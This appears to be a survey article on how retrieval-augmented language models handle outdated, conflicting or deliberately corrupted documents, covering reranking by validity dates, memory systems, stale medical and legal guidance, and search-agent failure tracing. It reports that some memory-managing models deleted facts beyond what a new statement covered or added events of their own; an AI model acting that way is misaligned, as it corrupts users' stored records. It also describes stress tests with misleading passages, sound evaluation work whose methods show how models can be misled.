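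Exact matching fails on short forms because "Ebrard now occupies the office" doesn't contain the string "Marcelo Ebrard". The program treats the sentence as a new fact and keeps the old one. Approximate matching compares groups of three letters, so it can link a surname to a full name, but not a nickname such as "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

The right statement was among GLM-4.6's four options 97% of the time with full names and 86% of the time with short forms. Most of its failures came from declining to link statements that belonged together. It had no list of names, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are worse at this task when they have the same information.

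Even with perfect matching, the score dropped to 82.7%, because the program also had to find the stored sentence. A question about "Marcelo Ebrard" may not be close enough to a sentence about "Ebrard" for embedding search to find it. Approximate matching scored 83.1% instead of 71.4% when it was also applied to the question. With the complete list of short forms, the same change raised current@1 from 77.6% to 91.2%.

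These results depend on which names are on the list. Approximate matching trailed perfect matching by 11.3 points when the list held only the subjects of the test questions, and by 28.6 points when it held 2,995 names. The test facts also concern 467 different subjects, so identifying the subject nearly always identifies the fact. If the store held Sagan's team, birthplace and date of birth, the search would also have to distinguish among those facts.

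### Ranking by when a rule applies

Overwriting the old version of a fact works for a rider's current team, but it would delete an old graduation rule that still applies to students who enrolled before 2021. Nam and colleagues instead keep all versions. Their method, TimelyRAG, first runs an ordinary search and then reorders the results by how well their validity intervals fit the question.

Its main measure is the distance between the time t in the question and the period in which a clause applies:

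- distance = 0 if t falls between the clause's start and end
- distance = the gap between t and the nearer boundary otherwise

Suppose a 30-day refund rule applied from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2022, and a 14-day rule replaced it the next day. For a question about a purchase on 1 July 2022, the old rule has a distance of 0 days because it applied on that date, while the new rule has a distance of 184 days because it took effect that much later. A search that always favoured the newest version would choose the wrong rule.

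The method can also take account of when the question was asked and when each document entered the collection. It rescales the combined distance to a value z from 0 to 1 among the candidates, and calculates:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × exp(−γz)

γ determines how quickly the score falls with distance, and α is the weight on time. The weight increases when the question names a date, especially a precise one. On the university rules, the best α was close to 1 for about 85% of questions, because the versions were too similar in text to tell apart.

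Nam and colleagues compared TimelyRAG with other uses of dates on TimelyQABench, their set of synthetic Korean regulations. The scores are nDCG@5, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the needed documents are near the top of the first five results:

| Method | With BM25 | With BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Dates added to the question | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| Documents outside their effective dates removed | 0.168 | 0.139 |
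| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Removal using the benchmark's true dates | 0.332 | 0.277 |

TimelyRAG did better than ordinary search, while filtering documents by date did worse. A filter removes a document from the results if the program has misread its dates, but a soft penalty leaves it in. The largest improvement in nDCG@10 was a relative gain of 28.6%, on terms of service with a third embedding model. Reordering the results added only two or three milliseconds per question.

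The absolute scores are still low. On university rules, with BM25, the share of questions with at least one needed document in the top ten rose only from 31.6% to 34.0%. TimelyRAG can't recover a document that the first search missed, and even perfect knowledge of the dates left most of the ranking problem unsolved. Even so, GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the answers produced with TimelyRAG in 56% to 66% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 13% to 15%.

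*NuggetIndex* (2026) reports a more extreme effect of strict filtering. On questions about facts that change over time, keeping only documents dated within 180 days of the question raised the share of retrieved statements that were valid from 84.0% to 92.1%. It also cut recall, the share of needed statements that the search found, from 49.7% to 0.2%. A document's date is a poor substitute for a validity interval because a statement can remain true for years after that date.

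Filters also need a way to interpret vague dates. DeFuzzRAG (Chen et al.) compared searches on 1,000 question-passage pairs with either exact dates or phrases such as "in the early 20th century". The vague phrases lowered one embedding model's hit rate from 79.1% to 67.1%. The proposed method uses a small language model to turn such phrases into date ranges, then keeps every passage whose range overlaps the period in the question. The paper reports a 15.7% improvement in hit rate. Overlap is a loose test. For a question about the Cold War before 1975, the method kept a passage comparing the Cold War with the Napoleonic era because the passage's estimated range was 1799 to 1991.

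### Removing old versions after the search

*Re3* (Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines a search that takes dates into account with a filter that removes outdated versions from the results. The encoder extracts any year, month and day from the question and each document, and uses them to adjust the embeddings. Its training also includes documents on the right subject with the wrong date, so that it learns to give them lower scores.

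The filter works on the documents that the search returns:

1. Llama 3 8B reads them together and extracts facts as a subject, a relation and a value, such as Shreveport, weather on 30 November, partly sunny.
2. The program groups facts with the same subject and relation.
3. If a group contains different values, the one from the most recently published document wins.
4. The program removes documents that support an older value and passes the rest to the reader.

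On HoH, the encoder made no difference because the questions contain no dates. The search found the needed evidence in the top five results for 79.0% of questions with or without the encoder. The filter still raised the accuracy of the reader, DeepSeek V3.2, from 59.0% to 63.4%. The prompts already showed publication dates where available and told the reader to prefer recent documents, so removing old versions helped beyond what those instructions achieved.

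The gain was much larger on weather forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, where several forecasts for the same day may conflict. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 87.3%. Most of that gain came from the encoder: accuracy was 84.5% with the encoder alone and 54.4% with the filter alone. Adding the filter to the encoder raised accuracy by less than three points, although Cao and colleagues present the overall gain as proof that the filter is necessary.

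The filter also added 1.66 seconds per question in a test on the forecasts with GPT-4o as the reader. Removing documents shortened the prompt by 58% and saved 0.90 seconds in generating the answer, so the total time rose from 3.19 to 3.98 seconds.

Re3 treats the newest document as correct, so its filter would remove a correct older page in favor of a false recent one. The filter is also unsuitable for questions about the past, such as "What was the forecast last week?", and the researchers recommend relaxing it or turning it off for these.

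### Retiring a fact when its replacement arrives

A system can also mark a fact as superseded when it stores the new version. Yadav, who develops a memory product called MemStrata, tested this approach on short statements about software. When a statement arrives, MemStrata extracts its subject, relation and value. If the store has a different value for the same subject and relation, MemStrata records an end date for the old fact and links it to the new one. The old fact stays in the store, but ordinary searches skip it.

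In four tests of 20 to 30 questions each, the reader, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, had to answer every question. With ordinary retrieval, it gave the outdated answer to 15% to 40% of the questions. With MemStrata, it made one such error on 30 questions about renamed functions and none in the other tests.

Yadav concludes that ordinary retrieval can't avoid these errors. That is true in this test, but the statements had no dates, so only their order of arrival showed which was current. MemStrata used that order, while the ordinary system had no access to it. A fairer comparison would include dates in the prompt, which nearly closed the gap in Murshed's tests.

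The approach also depends on extracting facts correctly. MemStrata detected about 97% of the changes in Yadav's uniform sentences but only about 44% in less regular text. An earlier version that merged similar statements more aggressively lost useful details. On 50 questions about facts that had not changed, it was 62% accurate, compared with 86% for ordinary retrieval.

Murshed tested what happens when the information about time is wrong. In separate runs, the program shuffled the dates of the statements or the order in which they arrived. The overwriting methods in this table match names exactly, and the scores are current@1:

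| Method | No errors | Dates shuffled | Arrival order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerank by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the new statement has a later date | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

A complete shuffle is unrealistic, but when a company imports old files, it is common for a few old versions to arrive after the new ones. When this happened for 10% of facts, overwriting with the latest arrival scored 87.5%. The reader could not detect these errors because the current version was no longer in the store.

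*When Old Facts Return* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a system rereads an old statement or a value changes back. If a program rereads last year's settings file, it may restore a value it had correctly replaced. A rule against restoring old values would prevent this, but it could also block a real change back to an earlier value. The researchers added such a rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so its performance on new ones is unknown.

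Products that implement these ideas don't always apply them when they search. Murshed ran three memory systems and a reconstruction of a published method, ERASE, on 150 facts, with Qwen2.5 14B as the reader:

- Graphiti marks old facts as invalid, and made 157 such markings for 179 changes. Its default search returns the invalid facts anyway, and the reader answered 59.3% of the questions correctly. Ranking the valid facts first raised this to 89.3%.
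- Mem0 updated stored facts on arrival in version 0.1.118, but version 2.0.11 only adds new ones. The reader's accuracy was 72.0% with the older version and 62.7% with the newer.
- LangMem rewrites stored memories. With Qwen managing the memories, the reader scored 83.3%. With GLM-4.6, it scored 61.3%, partly because GLM combined separate statements into career histories and added events from its own model memory.
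- ERASE has a language model keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts most similar to each new statement. With GLM making these decisions, the reader scored 98.0%. With Qwen, it scored 86.7%, because Qwen also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

### Labels that give away the answer

A test of old and new versions can be too easy if the old documents are labeled as old. A reader that sees "[OUTDATED]" beside one of two values can choose the other without comparing dates. Yadav reran an earlier test without this label. Accuracy fell by 14 points for retrieval with a reranker and by 18 for a method that judged similarity when storing facts, but by only 4 for MemStrata. The label had therefore helped the weaker methods more, which hid much of MemStrata's advantage.

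Yadav now requires the old and new statements to be identical except for the value that changed, and an automatic check rejects words such as "legacy", "deprecated" and "previous". *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly uses a language model to reject test documents with an explicit "archived", "outdated" or "superseded" label, so that only a document's date shows its age.

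These rules make it easier to tell whether a system can keep track of time, but they also remove clues that real collections sometimes provide, such as the labels some publishers put on withdrawn guidance or archived pages. Running the same test with and without the labels, as Yadav did, shows how much a system relies on them.

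## One outdated document against an answer the model already knows

When a search returns only one document about a fact, the reader can compare it only with the model's memory. If the document is stale and the memory is current, the system would do better without retrieval. Both of Murshed's readers lost all their right answers in this situation, but they had only a few. Ahmed and colleagues built a larger test from official guidance that later changed.

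### Matched documents for 317 reversals

The test covers 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the patient's heart still pumped normally. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

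Each reversal has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and one document for each answer. The researchers took the content from dated official sources, but the reader model doesn't receive those sources. Both documents consist of a single line, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015", followed by the recommendation.

In the standard version of the test, the prompt also tells the reader to follow the document if it conflicts with prior knowledge. The main measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without documents:

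overturn rate = right answers lost after adding the stale document ÷ right answers without documents

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly from memory. After it received the outdated document, 74 of those 83 answers were no longer correct, an overturn rate of 89%. The overturn rate excludes questions the model already got wrong from memory, which matters more for weaker models. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 51 of the 87 correctly from memory, and a plain accuracy score would mix its 36 earlier errors with those caused by retrieval.

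Most overturned answers changed to the old recommendation, though the measure also counts unclear responses. In one version of the medical test, the old recommendation replaced 33 of Qwen2.5 7B's 36 overturned answers and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B's 35.

### Losses by subject

This table shows the share of right answers that the outdated document overturned, with the counts in brackets:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
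|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% (39/51) | 62% (34/55) | 35% (17/48) | 54% (20/37) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% (47/55) | 61% (33/54) | 25% (12/48) | 41% (16/39) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% (37/56) | 20% (12/60) | 29% (11/38) | 42% (20/48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% (58/64) | 35% (26/75) | 17% (7/42) | 41% (21/51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74/83) | 26% (12/46) | 11% (2/18) | 13% (2/15) |

The Qwen and Llama results come from prompts that included an instruction to follow the document, and GPT-5.5 probably received the same instruction. Every model lost a larger share of its answers in medicine than in any other field. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Llama 3.1 70B lost a larger share than the 8B version in medicine and law, but a smaller share in software.

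GPT-5.5 did better outside medicine, but its software and policy results come from only 18 and 15 questions, respectively. The differences between subjects are also hard to explain, because each subject has its own questions and each model has its own set of right answers. The policy figures are less reliable because the automatic judge matched human labels on 84% of policy answers, compared with 94% to 96% in the other subjects.

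Ahmed and colleagues instead gave six Qwen and Llama models the matching current document for all 87 medical questions, again with the instruction to follow it. The models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier errors, and no right answer became wrong. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, corrected 35 of 36 errors.

That high uptake doesn't show good judgement, because a program that copied every document would correct all its errors when given current evidence and lose all its right answers when given stale evidence. Llama 3.1 70B came close in medicine, where it corrected 23 of 23 errors and lost 58 of 64 right answers.

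### How wording changes the result

Some of these losses are predictable when the prompt tells the model to follow the document. The researchers therefore varied the prompt on medical questions that each of two small models had answered correctly without documents. The document's header either gave only the year or also called the document "most current", and the prompt either included or left out the instruction to follow the document.

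| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, overturned | Llama 3.1 8B, overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral header, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" header, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral header, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" header, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral header, adding the instruction made each model lose another 19 right answers and recover none. But about a third of the answers changed even with the neutral header and no instruction, and that prompt is the closest of the four to an ordinary system.

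Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the "most current" label didn't cause the effect, but this is true only when the prompt tells the model to follow the document. Without that instruction, the label raised Qwen's overturn rate by 24 points. The label is false when the document is outdated, so part of this loss comes from a misleading header rather than the age of the advice.

Outside medicine, the prompt's wording usually mattered less. Between the mildest and the strongest prompt, Llama's overturn rate rose from 17% to 20% in law and from 16% to 29% in software. The exception was platform policy, where the rate rose from 15% to 42%.

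The models sometimes followed documents that they judged doubtful. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave each model the source date and the evaluation date, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 86 of the 87 current documents as current and 76 of the 87 outdated ones as uncertain. It still lost 36 of 49 right answers to outdated documents that it labelled uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled every outdated document as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the current ones, which made the label a much less reliable sign that a document was outdated.

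All these documents are far simpler than the pages a search returns. A real guideline explains its reasons, lists exceptions and may carry a notice of withdrawal, any of which could change how much a reader trusts it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a test that puts less pressure on the model. In one condition, the prompt gives the earlier recommendation with its year and asks what current clinical guidance recommends, without telling the model to follow the older text.

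### The same document at two dates

The current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a reader might find one recommendation more convincing for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a clear end date and changed only the evaluation date, keeping the old document, the question and the two answer options the same. For example, with a document about the Chevron doctrine, the old answer would be right in 2023 and wrong in 2025.

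The result is a gap, calculated as the share of old answers while the document is valid minus the share after it has expired. The gap is 100 points for a model that always switches at the right time and zero for one that ignores the date, whichever answer it gives more often. Some prompts also included a sentence or a small table showing when the document stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
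|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 points | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models made the required switch on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. When the prompt also stated the end of validity, Qwen2.5 72B switched on all 50, and Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 or 50, depending on the format.

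The researchers interpret this as a difference between having information about time and using it. But the two tasks also require different knowledge. If a document dates from 2015 and the question from 2025, the model has to recall that a court changed the rule in 2024, because the two dates don't show it. With a stated end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The results cover all 50 reversals, including any that a model had never learned about, so the small gaps may partly reflect missing knowledge.

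This also explains why dates helped so much more in Murshed's test, where the reader saw two versions of a fact and could choose the later one. When the reader sees only one dated document, it has no second date to compare.

### Moving the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues then examined how a document's stated expiry date affects the answer. They ran the same prompt with two evaluation dates, one when the document was valid and one after it had expired. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and revises them through a series of layers. The researchers copied the numbers for the evaluation date from the valid run into the expired run and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the old answer.

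Copying the activations for the evaluation date from one prompt to the other moved the preference by 23.08 units in Qwen2.5 72B, compared with a difference of 23.07 between the two unmodified prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B it moved by 7.82, compared with 7.78. The close match isn't very surprising, because the prompts differed only in the evaluation date and the researchers made the swap at the first layer, so it had almost the same effect as editing the date in the text. Copying the activations for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by 0.04 or less.

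At the point where the model is about to answer, 75% of the change's effect had appeared by layer 39 in Llama and 80% by layer 63 in Qwen. Much of the early effect came from attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. The same attention components helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. So the models seem to use a general ability to compare quantities rather than a separate mechanism for expired evidence.

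These experiments used 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched correctly, so they help explain successful switches but not why models fail to switch when they see only dates. The researchers also tried to repair failures by pushing Qwen2.5 7B's internal numbers toward the current answer, but this restored at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones. Random pushes of the same strength did about as well.

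### Reranking by date

Another remedy is to stop the outdated document from reaching the reader. The researchers built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question and reranked the top four search results with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 for wording that signals a replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. If the index covers 1990 to 2025, a 2010 document gets 20/35, or 0.57, and a 2024 document gets 34/35, or 0.97. The newer document therefore gains 0.2 points over the older one, which can offset a similarity score 0.4 lower.

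| Subject and reader | Wrong answers, ordinary search | Wrong answers, reranked with correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reduction was 4.6 to 10.0 points. These percentages match fractions of all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, so they appear to include questions the models couldn't answer from memory. They aren't directly comparable with the overturn rates.

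More than half the answers were still wrong after reranking. Reader models almost always follow a current document, so the reranker probably put the wrong document first in most of these cases. In an easier test, where the current document was available with a correct date, a rule that favoured recent documents eliminated all 16 of GPT-4o's errors on 66 questions.

When the documents had no dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and the other got worse by about 1. When the dates were incorrect, the reranker never chose the current document in any of the four subjects and did worse than ordinary search.

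### Conflicts with invented errors

Long before this study, researchers tested how models handle documents that conflict with their memory, mostly by putting errors into the documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They changed the answer in the supporting document by varying amounts. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

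Models were less likely to follow a document when its error was larger. One document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, while GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. When the document was altered to give 45 mg, GPT-4o accepted that figure, but when it was altered to give 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. These results suggest that a stale document is most dangerous when the old value is close to the new one or the model assigns a low probability to its own answer.

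In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues examined the reverse case, in which the model's memory was wrong and a real document was right. Three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues reported rates of up to 75% on news questions, using documents in which they had swapped one name for another. The two studies used different models, but the crude swaps probably also made the earlier documents less believable.

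Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared several kinds of error. They turned exam questions into short reference articles that give the right answer, and had Claude 3 Haiku corrupt each article in four ways at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 multiple-choice questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 evaluations. The scores for the corrupted articles are averages over the three levels:

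| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic sentences added | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Error in a number | 96.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradicting claim added | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
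| Right answer replaced | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

Knowing more answers from memory didn't protect a model from being misled. Qwen3 32B had a higher closed-book score than Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell to 29.9% when the articles gave wrong answers. On at least 53% of the questions, it could answer correctly from memory but failed when given the article. Opus scored only 4 points below its closed-book score.

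Number errors have a small effect partly because the article still names the correct option and the grader checks only the letter. The same error in a drug dose could be dangerous in a written answer.

Yang and colleagues also report that replaced answers and contradictions misled models on 25% to 72% of the questions they could answer with correct documents. The 25% minimum can't apply to both kinds of error, because Opus lost only about 11 points to contradictions. This measure also differs from an overturn rate, because it includes questions that a model can't answer from memory. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.6% of the questions with correct documents but only 42.3% without any, so most of the questions counted for it are of that kind.

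### Instructions that favour one source

A separate benchmark with nearly the same name uses a measure closer to the overturn rate. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer. Their misleading rate is the share of questions that the model first answers correctly from memory and then, given the edited passage, answers with that wrong answer. Unclear responses and unrelated errors don't count, so the measure is narrower than the one for the 317 reversals.

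The researchers tested 15 systems with two instructions. The strict one made the documents "the primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one told the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. These are some of the misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage:

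| System | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

The four agents trained to use search, including Search-R1, were the most easily misled group under both instructions. The average difference between the instructions was 10.9 to 13.5 points across three sets of questions. Errors near the end of a passage misled models more often than errors in the middle, though not in every system. Six people checked 1,000 of the edited passages and judged 88% sound in every respect. The difference between the instructions was slightly larger when only those passages were used.

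In a separate test of 500 questions by Zhou and colleagues, the strict instruction increased the harm from misleading documents without a measurable gain in corrections. It raised Llama 3 8B's misleading rate from 50.5% to 64.5%. When the documents were correct, the model fixed 72.4% of its earlier errors with the soft instruction and 70.4% with the strict one. For Qwen3 8B, the misleading rate rose from 54.2% to 63.8%, while corrections stayed at 73%.

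Asking a model to check a document can also make it more likely to repeat the document's false answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models with questions about dated events and passages that supported an invented answer. The baseline prompt let the model resolve conflicts by what it believed. A second prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or abstain. For events before the models' training ended, GPT-5.1 gave the invented answer 42.7% of the time with the baseline prompt and 74.8% with the second, while o4-mini's rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. The increase was larger on questions the models could answer from memory.

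The checking prompt caused problems because it gave the passage priority. On 902 questions about later events, telling models to put the passage first increased errors even without a check, and adding the check reduced errors in all five models tested. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and favoured the model's memory restored at least 82.5% of the right answers lost under the checking prompt, with almost no loss when the passage was true.

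Trusting the model's memory over a retrieved document is riskier when facts can change. The questions in Lai and Huang's test have fixed answers, such as whom Joe Biden chose for a post in December 2020. But if a rule changed after the model was trained, a model that trusts its memory will keep giving the old rule, which is the error retrieval is supposed to prevent.

### What an invented error leaves out

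Invented errors are useful for measuring how readily a model abandons a correct answer, because researchers can produce thousands of them, change one statement at a time and compare different prompts on identical passages. Yang and colleagues present replaced answers as a stand-in for stale content and other faults, but they regard their results as comparisons between systems, not as forecasts of failure rates in real collections.

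On English medical exam questions, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 adopted the invented answer 21.4% of the time under the strict instruction, whereas outdated advice overturned 89% of GPT-5.5's right answers in medicine. The tests used different models, passages and scoring rules, so the whole difference can't be due to whether the error was invented or outdated. But there are good reasons to expect outdated advice to be more persuasive.

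An outdated answer was once true, so the model may have read it many times in training. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes four open models that preferred an outdated fact even though they had learned its replacement. Adding a date to the prompt led the models to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. A stale document could push such a model back toward the outdated answer it already favoured, whereas a model usually hasn't learned an invented error in training.

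Outdated advice is also likely to sound reasonable. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, false documents about facts that the models reliably knew. The models usually adopted the false answer, except on an older benchmark whose claims openly contradict common knowledge. They pointed out the conflict in only about a third of responses, and least often for the psychology documents, which were the most convincing. Tests with absurd errors therefore probably underestimate the harm from a guideline that doctors followed until recently.

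An invented error is wrong at every evaluation date, so it can't show whether a reader model would correctly use a document in 2023 and correctly reject the same document in 2025. A reader model could even pass every test of this kind by rejecting all documents that contradict its memory, but it would then also reject the current document that should correct it.

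## Live web search on fast-changing facts

Tests that put documents into the prompt by hand leave out the search. On the live web, a model writes its own queries, looks through the results and often searches several more times before it answers. An error at any of these steps can lead to a wrong answer, and the final score doesn't show which step caused it.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (October 2026), Tianyi Hu and colleagues try to separate the steps at which search-augmented models fail. Their suite, TREK, has three parts. TREKTrace assigns each failure to a step, TREKBench-Wild tests models on the live web, and TREKBench-Ctrl tests them on a fixed set of pages that includes misleading ones.

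### From the query to the answer

One of TREK's examples concerns the record for the most Album of the Year awards. Until February 2024, the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four wins each. A model that searches for the current record can fail in four ways:

- **Pre-retrieval:** The query is flawed. If the model adds "2023" to it, the search will favour pages about the old tie.
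- **Retrieval:** The query is sensible, but no page with the answer comes back, perhaps because older pages rank above the new one.
- **Distraction:** The right page comes back, but another page leads the model to a different answer. It might report the old tie, or name Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists only.
- **Interpretation:** The model gets the answer wrong even when it has only the right page, for instance because it misreads a table.

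Search agents can write poor queries when they treat an outdated fact as current. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents can find a change when a question asks about it, but often don't look for one the question doesn't mention.

A search service can also return the right address with old contents. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a test of four companies' services on 90 public pages. The researchers asked about each page twice at the same time, once at its normal address and once with a random tag that forced a new download. Anthropic's service gave 20 outdated answers at the normal addresses and 3 wrong answers at the tagged ones. The counts were 12 and 4 for xAI, 17 and 13 for Google, and 10 and 9 for OpenAI. Only Anthropic's difference was too large to attribute to chance. The method for spotting outdated answers caught about half of them, so the true numbers are probably higher.

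### Tracing a wrong answer

TREKTrace needs the question, the reference answer, the pages that support it (the "gold" pages), and a record of the model's queries and search results. For each wrong answer, it does the following:

1. Compare the addresses of the gold pages with every address the search returned. If they all appear, the model had the evidence, so go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, have a judge model extract the deciding fact from the gold pages and look for it in the pages that did come back. If it is there, go to step 4.
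3. If the fact is missing, have the judge assess the queries. If they asked for the right subject, fact and time, record a retrieval failure. If not, record a pre-retrieval failure.
4. Whatever the outcome so far, run the tested model again with only the gold pages. If it still answers wrongly, record an interpretation failure and stop.
5. If it answers correctly, run it once more with the gold pages and everything the original search returned. If it now answers wrongly, record distraction.

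TREKTrace labels a case as random if no step records a failure, since the model answered correctly both times it had the evidence. A case can also receive two labels, one from the search and one from the reruns.

The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals or special training, but its labels have limits. A page counts as retrieved if its address appeared in the results, even if the model never opened it or the service supplied an old copy. Each rerun happens only once, so some labels may reflect chance. GPT-5.4 was both the default judge and one of the tested models.

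Two doctoral students checked 94 failures and agreed closely with the program (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They started from the program's labels and evidence, which may have made agreement more likely. Most disagreements were over cases where the program recorded a retrieval failure even though another page in the results had the same information.

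### Results on 144 questions

TREKBench-Wild combines 49 fast-changing, multi-hop questions from FreshQA, 64 fast-changing questions from SealQA, and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a 2025 benchmark for search agents. These are some of the results with high reasoning effort:

| Model | No search | With search | With search, SealQA questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
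| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.4 could answer nearly half the questions from memory. Its training data ran to August 2025, and 91 of the questions ask about the state of the world in 2025. With search but without high reasoning effort, it scored only 44.4%. It scored higher at high effort, but it also read about four times as much text, so the gain may come from more searching as well as more careful reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve at high effort.

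Hu and colleagues then traced the failures of the two best systems. Errors after retrieval were involved in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while errors before or during retrieval were involved in 27.8% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main cause for both systems. These percentages, together with the published significance tests, correspond to 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The numbers are small, but the pattern is clear, since 13 of GPT-5.4's failures and 20 of Gemini's involved only an error after retrieval.

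GPT-5.4 had 43 answers graded as wrong, and Gemini had 51. Before tracing failures, the researchers set aside cases where the answer key or the automatic grader was at fault. Judging by the counts, they excluded 25 cases for each model, mostly or entirely for this reason. More than half of GPT-5.4's recorded errors may therefore be mistakes in the benchmark, in which case the model's true accuracy could be well above 70%.

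Changing facts caused 86% of the errors in the answer key. The correct answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the gold page no longer supported the answer key's answer in another 10%. The prompts may have contributed. For FreshQA and SealQA questions, they define "current" as the end of a given year, although the key may date from earlier that year. For InfoDeepSeek questions, they add no date.

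### A strong search tool

The finding that most failures come after retrieval also depends on the search tool. The researchers ran two models with several tools and obtained these overall scores:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

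GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four search tools than with no search. On the InfoDeepSeek questions, Tavily lowered its score from 54.8% to 19.4%, while OpenAI's own tool raised it to 77.4%. Qwen3.8 got fewer answers right without search, so it had fewer to lose, and it improved with every tool.

Both sets of traced failures came from runs that used OpenAI's search. Google's tool doesn't show its search results, so Hu and colleagues had Gemini send its queries through an OpenAI model. With a weaker search tool, missing evidence would probably account for more of the failures.

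### The newest-document shortcut

The researchers also wanted fixed sets of pages so that others could repeat their tests. In the two existing sets they examined, LongSeal and HoH, nearly all the distractors were older than the page with the right answer. A model could therefore answer correctly by always choosing the newest document, without working out which document applied to the question.

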